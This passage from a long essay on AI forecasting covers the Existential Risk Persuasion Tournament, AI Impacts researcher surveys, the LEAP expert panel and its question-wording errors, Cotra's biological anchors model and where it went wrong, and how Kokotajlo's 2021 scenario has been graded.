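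Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did. The gain was about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to around the 84th percentile. A median partly cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones, and nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. Even the medians showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule, and they didn't beat extrapolating the trend.

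### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

Short-run accuracy has so far not helped readers decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and found no consistent difference in the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, for AI and the other threats, and none was statistically significant.

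Among these participants, on these questions, the better forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI. This weakens one argument for deferring to the superforecasters, which is that better forecasters are less worried. It also means that the experts' smaller errors on AI benchmarks are not enough reason to defer to the experts instead.

Skill at short-run forecasting may still be useful for the long run, despite the near-zero correlation. A few dozen questions measure skill poorly, and luck in the scores pushes any correlation towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in people's accuracy scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as 0.15, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 169 people. Most of the questions also weren't about AI, and someone who understands hydrogen prices well may have no special insight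 into AI.

The short-run questions were also unlikely to show a large difference in accuracy between the two sides, because people who disagreed enormously about 2100 often made similar forecasts for 2024. Since nobody knows the true risk, the correlation can only compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their opinions about the risk. Even if every accurate forecaster had put it at 0.1%, they could all have been wrong.

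Some evidence suggests that longer forecasts are possible. Rosenberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Tetlock in which experts looking 25 years ahead beat simple base rates on at least some types of question, although they were much less accurate than when looking two years ahead. That work concerned slow-moving political variables, and it doesn't show how fast accuracy falls over 75 years or for unprecedented events.

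### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The resolution rule is unusual because one person's judgment decides the outcome. Bostrom could decline to give an opinion or use a stricter definition than the forecasters had in mind.

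Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research and development, the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the US economy from software and information services. These could separate the groups better than benchmark scores, since experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about AI's effect on the economy than about its capabilities. Outside AI, participants forecast global temperatures, the growth of solar and wind power, the cost of clean hydrogen, and the use of nuclear weapons. They also forecast the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, and both groups expected about two.

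Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration will resolve by the same year. The institute can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about 2100. It has not settled how far to trust the winning side's estimate of long-run risk.

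## Surveys of AI researchers and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Fewer than a hundred experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted four months. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys far more people for about 15 minutes each. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, it invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues to estimate when machines would reach various abilities. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the paper about the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was the 16th most discussed paper in the world that year.

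The table gives the dates by which researchers in the first three surveys estimated a 50% chance of reaching each of two milestones. Both milestones require unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

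Half the respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half give their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The published date is where the average curve reaches 50%, so 2047 is not the median researcher's own answer. The exception is the 2016 survey's date for occupations, which is the survey year plus the median answer of 100 years.

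The date for "every task" hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave it as 2059 and described the wait as eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those eight years were just the time between the surveys. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which may explain much of the change. AI Impacts also invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, so the two surveys sampled somewhat different populations.

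In September 2026, AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which reports the results of the December 2024 survey.

### Every task and every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that AI researchers expect machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than they expect machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts tells respondents to consider only what is feasible.

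AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual had to notice the conflict. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether researchers really expect machines that outdo people at everything to make so little difference for generations. He suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard. It is hard to see why such machines should need another 69 years to take over whole jobs. Someone could reply that a worker also has to decide which tasks to do and in what order, but deciding is work too.

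The simplest explanation is that many researchers have no settled date in mind, and the wording affects what they picture. A question about tasks may make them think of work a language model already does, while one about occupations may make them think of a surgeon. Quoting either date alone as "what AI researchers expect" is therefore misleading. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and recommends giving two points on the resulting curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a median.

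Survey forecasts seem to depend less on who responds than on how the questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. But AI Impacts pays respondents, sends reminders and describes the topic vaguely, and it has compared respondents with non-respondents. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond and tended to expect human-level machines sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

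### What an anonymous median leaves out

AI Impacts publishes combined results, sends many of its questions to only a fraction of respondents, and recruits afresh for each survey. If machines can do every task by 2047, readers could say that the 2023 survey was right, but they couldn't identify which researchers were. Individual respondents don't build up track records, so a later survey can't give more weight to those who did well in an earlier one.

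*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a small group of people who answered surveys in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined forecast for human-level machines moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. Surveying the same people twice rules out a change in who is answering as the cause of a shift in the forecast.

Critics also have no argument to test when a median is published without reasons. A researcher who answered 2060 may have expected a shortage of computing power or simply picked a round number. If AI arrives much sooner, nobody can tell which assumption failed. Steinhardt, by contrast, could check his list of expected improvements on MATH to find the one he had underestimated.

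Grace makes a more modest case for the surveys. She writes in the FAQ that the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates, and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable. But an anonymous survey can refute a false claim about what researchers believe, even if their beliefs turn out to be wrong. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worried about human extinction, yet the median respondent gives at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, as does the median respondent among those who had thought little about the subject.

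### How the panel works

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which has a smaller sample but follows the same people over time. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom were especially engaged participants in earlier research.

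The panel answers questions in waves, each with a few themes, such as robotics or AI's effect on science. The institute calls the waves monthly, though the eighth closed in May 2026, about eleven months after the first began. It plans to continue into 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that launched the project, includes each survey question and its results. An outsider soon used it to check a headline against the wording of the question.

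Panellists also explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The institute uses some of this material to write new questions. For instance, it asked panellists to list the cognitive limitations of AI and turned the most common answers into a question for the next wave. The explanations show when panellists agree for different reasons. In wave 4, which covered AI research and the companies behind it, some panellists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff. A panellist from each group can give similar numbers for 2026, but the two should disagree sharply about 2030.

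An early finding was that forecasts differed little between the four professions, contrary to the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and people at AI companies are enthusiastic. The institute compared the professions in pairs on each suitable question, and only 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Disagreement was much larger within each profession than between professions.

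### Forecasts that readers can already check

Most of LEAP's questions concern 2030 or 2040, but some of the answers are already out of date. The figures for FrontierMath, revenue and work come from Todd, a panel member who has since ranked groups of forecasters by accuracy.

| Question | Forecast | Value so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath solved almost completely by the end of 2030 | Expected by 23% of experts and 6% of the public | 94% in September 2026 |
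| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| Share of US work assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | About 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

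Even the panel's optimists underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Todd forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists did, but the best score passed that level a year early. He now thinks he was wrong to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as small, because on a benchmark where scores grow by a steady ratio, it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He also thinks he put too much weight on the chance that the faster progress since 2024 would return to its earlier rate.

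The median expert in wave 4 expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. GPT-5.2 therefore reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

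That miss amounts to only about three problems. A reader pointed out that the hard section had just 15 at the time, so the median forecast was equivalent to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 had five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, but the benchmark can't measure by how much because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

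Revenue figures have a different weakness, in that they depend on the accounting method. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI included an adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. A forecast that is $10 billion too low under one method could be about right under another.

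The time-horizon question is the most revealing because readers can work out the growth rate the panel expected. When the wave 8 survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach the experts' median of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months, slightly slower than the long-run trend that Cotra had started from in January. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median and close to the medians of the other two groups.

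The final figure for 2026 will almost certainly be well above all three medians. METR estimated in November that 50% horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If 80% horizons doubled at that rate from May, they would reach about 14 hours by the end of December.

The experts' longer-term forecast is harder to explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median year for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success as 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Since the experts expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, their forecast implies that the horizon, which had been doubling within months, would then take between two and a half and three years to double. Experts might expect such a slowdown if they thought money, chips or electricity would run short, but it is a strong claim about a trend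 that had recently been speeding up.

These early results may make the panel look more biased than it is. A forecast that was too low can be proved wrong years before its deadline, as soon as the real figure passes it, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. The first misses in a fast-moving field will therefore nearly always be underestimates. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

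Other forecasts could still turn out too high. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expects 20% by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts on about a quarter of the questions where higher numbers clearly mean more progress, and more progress on only 4%. So the results of a few questions like the one on driverless cars could show which group was more accurate.

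### The Millennium Prize problems

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematics problem like the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd reports that the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054.

The LEAP experts were more optimistic. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040, which puts their 50% date at least 14 years earlier than the researchers'. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since helping with a proof is easier than finding one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* omits this distinction and describes the same LEAP forecast as the likelihood of AI "solving" a problem.

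It took AI less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

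The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. The survey was anonymous and recorded only the dates, so it is hard to learn much from this error. Perhaps most respondents thought mathematics needed an ability that language models lacked, or perhaps they extrapolated from models that still made arithmetic mistakes.

The LEAP forecast of 60% by 2040 implies a chance of only about 6% a year at a steady rate, and the panellists presumably expected a lower chance in the early years. The forecast is therefore weaker than a figure above 50% makes it look. Todd, who considered himself optimistic about AI, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers was quite different from having a new insight.

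Because LEAP keeps individual answers, the institute can identify which experts were less surprised. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If the question resolves "yes", the logarithmic penalty is 0.21 for someone who said 81% and 1.20 for someone who said 30%. One question can't show that the first group understands AI better, but readers can look up what its members wrote and check their forecasts on other questions. The wording "substantially assist" was also sensible, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis and people could argue for a long time about whether AI "solved" it.

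### A percentage that was not a probability

LEAP's first wave presented panellists with three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, found that panellists had instead been asked to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match when 2030 ends.

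That is a forecast of a vote share. Bouchard compared it to an election. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning is not necessarily 55% and could well be 90%.

Suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

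0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

but the single most likely share is 10%. She could sensibly answer with either number, and neither is her probability of 20%. Some panellists probably overlooked the distinction and just gave their probability. Nobody can now separate these groups, so the 23% remains hard to interpret even with the right description.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the design on the grounds that people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can observe what the panel says and reward those who predicted it. The design resembles the reciprocal scoring that the institute used for forecasts about 2100. It gives the institute a way to score answers, but it doesn't record what each panellist believes. A second question asking for the panellist's own probability would have done that.

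Murphy first agreed to add that each scenario was only the "best match" of the three. By 2 December 2025, after a second critic, who writes as titotal, had made the same point, the institute had corrected the white paper and the launch post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction came less than three weeks after Bouchard's first post, and it was possible only because the institute had published the exact question.

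Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard thought this extremely ambitious for 2030 and feared that calling it "slow" would push people's forecasts upwards. Murphy replied that panellists who expected less progress than this could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level.

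Events have since weakened part of this complaint, though not the part about robots. In the slow scenario, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems, which was out of date in mathematics by autumn 2026. But the label could have influenced people's answers whether or not the scenario was realistic. The only way to find out is to give different versions to different people, and Murphy said LEAP was running such tests.

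Bouchard also cited an example from the institute's earlier work. When the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Murphy considered this a problem with measuring very small probabilities, not with question phrasing in general. Even so, the gap is a reason to be careful with the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys.

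### What changed between the first wave and the eighth

In wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will matter by 2040. It uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. These are the average levels expected by people who answered both times:

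| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are more trustworthy than those in the AI Impacts surveys or on Metaculus, because the same people answered each time. They are also small. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The superforecasters moved further than the experts and ended up closer to them. An expert who thinks that AI's effect on society depends mainly on how quickly people adopt it can raise her forecasts for mathematics and programming without raising this one, and not contradict herself.

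Wave 8 also asked about artificial general intelligence, which LEAP defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would judge such a system to exist before 2100. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

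These dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, which the experts consider 80% likely. Their overall forecast therefore reaches 50% when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). That happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065, around 2057. The institute's heading gives a median of 2050 without stating the condition.

LEAP's definition is easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, since it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. Yet the LEAP experts gave a later date than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for "every task" in 2023, though a far earlier one than the 2116 those researchers gave for "every occupation".

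Wave 8 avoided the first wave's mistake because panellists were asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, rather than the share who will. But the answer still depends on the panellists' opinion, and the institute plans to stop surveying them in 2028. If general AI arrives around 2050, someone will have to reassemble the panel to resolve the question.

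## The biological anchors forecast of 2020 and where it went wrong

In 2020 Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, published a date for transformative AI together with the whole calculation behind it, whereas AI Impacts published researchers' dates without their reasons. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster. She used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then worked out when someone could afford it.

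The basic idea was old. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing speed in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's version was far more detailed, at over 200 pages with appendices according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, along with the model's code and a tool for seeing what other people would enter for each input. She warned that there might be errors and asked readers not to share the main charts on social media.

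### From brains to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. For a neural network about as powerful as a brain, she multiplied three quantities:

Training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the network performs per second of experience. She set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. D is the number of data points the network has to learn from. D grows with the number of adjustable values in the network, and was about 22 trillion for her median network. H, the "effective horizon length", is how many seconds of experience make up one data point. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, so H is about a second. For a model learning how to master new skills over several months, a single data point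 might take all of those months.

With H at 32 seconds, the product is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With H at a year it is about a million times larger. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called H her "biggest source of uncertainty", so she split this approach into three anchors with different horizons. She added three more that did not depend on H in the same way:

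| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation while a person grows up, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, data points of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, data points of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
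| Long horizon | Brain-like network, data points of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even more than evolution used | | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgment and explained each one. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used 10²³ FLOP at a cost of about $1 million. She reasoned that if only slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it. She thought a 25% weight on "none of these" was defensible but could not see how anyone would justify 50%.

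### When someone could pay for it

Cotra then forecast that hardware would get cheaper, better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and companies would spend more on their largest training runs.

A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these estimates combine. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP required under this anchor would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. She expected computation per dollar to double every two and a half years, making computation about 4,000 times cheaper by 2050. She also expected better algorithms to halve the FLOP required every two years, up to a limit of about a thousandfold. Together, these changes would reduce the cost in 2050 to about $73 billion, which a very large company or a government might pay.

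In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the full model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Her conservative settings moved the median to 2090, and her aggressive settings moved it to 2040.

### What critics said at the time

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law (the long trend towards cheaper computing) would continue. Cotra's settings gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The chance fell to 52% if hardware improved by only about 900 times in total, and to 34% if it didn't improve at all. Hardware was less decisive than he suggested, because getting from 78% to 52% took a 10,000-fold cut in the assumed improvement. But his general point was that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and that many of Cotra's inputs were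 loose guesses. He also mentioned that the 34% relied on her forecast for algorithms, which came mainly from one paper about image recognition.

Cotra had said much the same herself. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, and she had spent less time on them than on any other main component. The input that turned out to be wrong was algorithmic progress, not the horizon length (H), which she was most uncertain about and had discussed at length.

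Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Ajeya Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she had entered some rates of change as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. A range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates, and it might also have shown how much the forecast depended on that input.

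Other critics doubted the anchors themselves. David Roodman, in an April 2020 review quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, criticised Cotra's "ecumenical" approach of mixing them. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) praised the report but argued that estimates spread over more than 20 orders of magnitude should do little to reduce anyone's uncertainty. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way of setting rough limits. That defence works better for the later limit than the earlier one, because faster progress than Cotra assumed could undermine the claim that transformative AI probably won't arrive before the 2030s, but not the claim that it will probably arrive this century.

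In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could have built in 1900 just by spending more. He also argued, without relying on that expectation, that 2050 was too late. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, and if existing methods worked sooner, the date would be earlier anyway.

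### The 2022 revision

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the chance by 2030 at 15%. Her biggest change was to what she thought the first transformative system had to do. She had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. Now she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. Programming also seemed learnable with short horizons, so she put more weight on the anchors that required less training compute.

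She had also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed, an error equal to about eight years of hardware progress at the rate she had forecast. Progress on some benchmarks had also surprised forecasters, as it had in Steinhardt's contest.

Her list did not include a new measurement of algorithmic progress, although she expected growing investment to speed up research. In 2022, a reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* was already questioning the input that failed. The reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, having heard that newer data suggested one year.

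### Six years of data

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander compared the forecasts with the outcomes. He found that Cotra had come close on the growth in spending and the fall in hardware prices, so she had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she had expected to be about 30% a year. Epoch AI estimated the actual rate at about 200%, meaning that the computation needed for a given result fell by two-thirds every year.

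Over five years, growth of 30% a year compounds to 1.3⁵, or about 3.7 times, while tripling every year compounds to 3⁵, or 243 times. So by 2025 the same hardware could do about 65 times as much useful training as she had expected.

Her figure came from a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020) of six leading programs, dating from 2012 to 2019, that sort photographs from the ImageNet collection. They measured how much computation each program needed to match AlexNet, the winner in 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need advances in several areas at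 once. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust the rate the other way.

| Assumed rate | Improvement per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast, as Alexander summarises it | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |
| ImageNet study without her adjustment | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| Epoch AI's estimate for language models | 3 times | 243 times |

Her adjustment therefore explains only about a third of the error, measured in multiples. The rest came from the study itself. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithmic progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made most of the obvious improvements. Training the world's best language model is always a hard task, while matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy one by 2019.

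The actual rate is uncertain too. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the least computation any model needed to reach a given score fell 60-fold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits one well-known innovation with a two- or threefold gain and five others with less than 1.5 times combined. These estimates count different things as algorithms, and some of the gains they count may come from better training data. Cotra's 30% looks too low against either Epoch AI's figure or MIRI's, but measuring her error precisely would require an agreed definition of algorithmic progress.

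### Correcting the calculation

Cotra published each input separately, so a reviewer could find the bad one without rejecting the others. Before most of the outcomes were known, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared her forecasts for hardware prices, spending and algorithms with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

Alexander writes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. His evidence is a recalculation by John Crox, *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), but Crox used a later model by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Using Epoch AI's figures for both computation and algorithms, Crox moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He reached about 2030 only by also assuming that the AI systems of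 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to ground in data.

The simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor has a similar problem, because Cotra capped the total improvement in algorithms at about a thousandfold. If algorithms improved threefold every year, they would reach the cap after a little over six years, and the $73 billion training run would still become possible in 2050. Without the cap, the date would be about 2031. Someone correcting the rate would have to raise the cap as well, and the new cap would be another guess.

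### What a public model cannot settle

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. A sceptic asked him why, if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that they start from an intuition and look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

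A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised the same suspicion about Cotra. The reader suggested that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date, without meaning to deceive anyone. This can't be tested, but Cotra wrote in 2022 that she felt some pressure not to revise too far, because a big change would make her earlier views look unreasonable. She also wrote that most of her friends expected AI soon, which pushed her the other way.

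Readers can also mistake a guess for a measurement when it comes with two hundred pages of careful work. Cotra put her warning about algorithms in the text, where anyone quoting "2050" could leave it out, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought most readers looked only at the default median. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) went further, calling it a mistake to publish an estimate that needed so many caveats. That seems too strong, because without the estimate nobody would have had the inputs to correct. She could easily have put "one paper, little research" next to the number in the summary.

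Cotra's success in forecasting spending and hardware is little evidence of whether her anchors were right. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows how much computation it takes, and strictly speaking her median of 2050 is still unresolved. Alexander considers that date no longer plausible, though in spring 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave the same year for a somewhat similar milestone.

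He also argues that the version of the anchor with a horizon of seconds is already ruled out, because METR has found that AI can do tasks of that length and much longer ones, yet AI hasn't transformed the economy. But METR measures how long a task a trained model can complete, while Cotra's H is how much experience goes into each data point during training. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, where H is about a second, and they now complete tasks that take people a day. If anything, that is evidence for the short horizons to which she gave only 20%.

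## AI 2027: a scenario graded by its own authors

Cotra calculated a date for transformative AI but wrote little about the years before it. In August 2021 Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, tried to describe those years as a story in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He invented a history of 2022, supposed that it had happened, wrote 2023 to follow from it, and continued year by year until 2026. He gave no probabilities and expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story. He wrote that anyone who later held the differences against him should produce their own equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

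He published his story fifteen months before ChatGPT came out. In it, people pay for chatbots in 2022 because they are fun, and by 2023 the hype is "insane". In 2024 the United States and China use export controls to fight over chips. In 2025 companies lose interest in making models bigger and work on making them run longer before they answer. In 2026 AI assistants start to do useful work, though world economic growth hasn't sped up.

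### How the 2021 story held up

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Just over half of the predictions were fully right, though the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Spicer found the technical predictions more accurate than the social ones. He also rated how hard each prediction had been, and none of the wrong predictions was something most experts already expected.

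These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. He also had to decide which sentences counted as predictions, and he included "the hype is building". He changed several scores after showing the grades to Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, but Lifland did not check them all.

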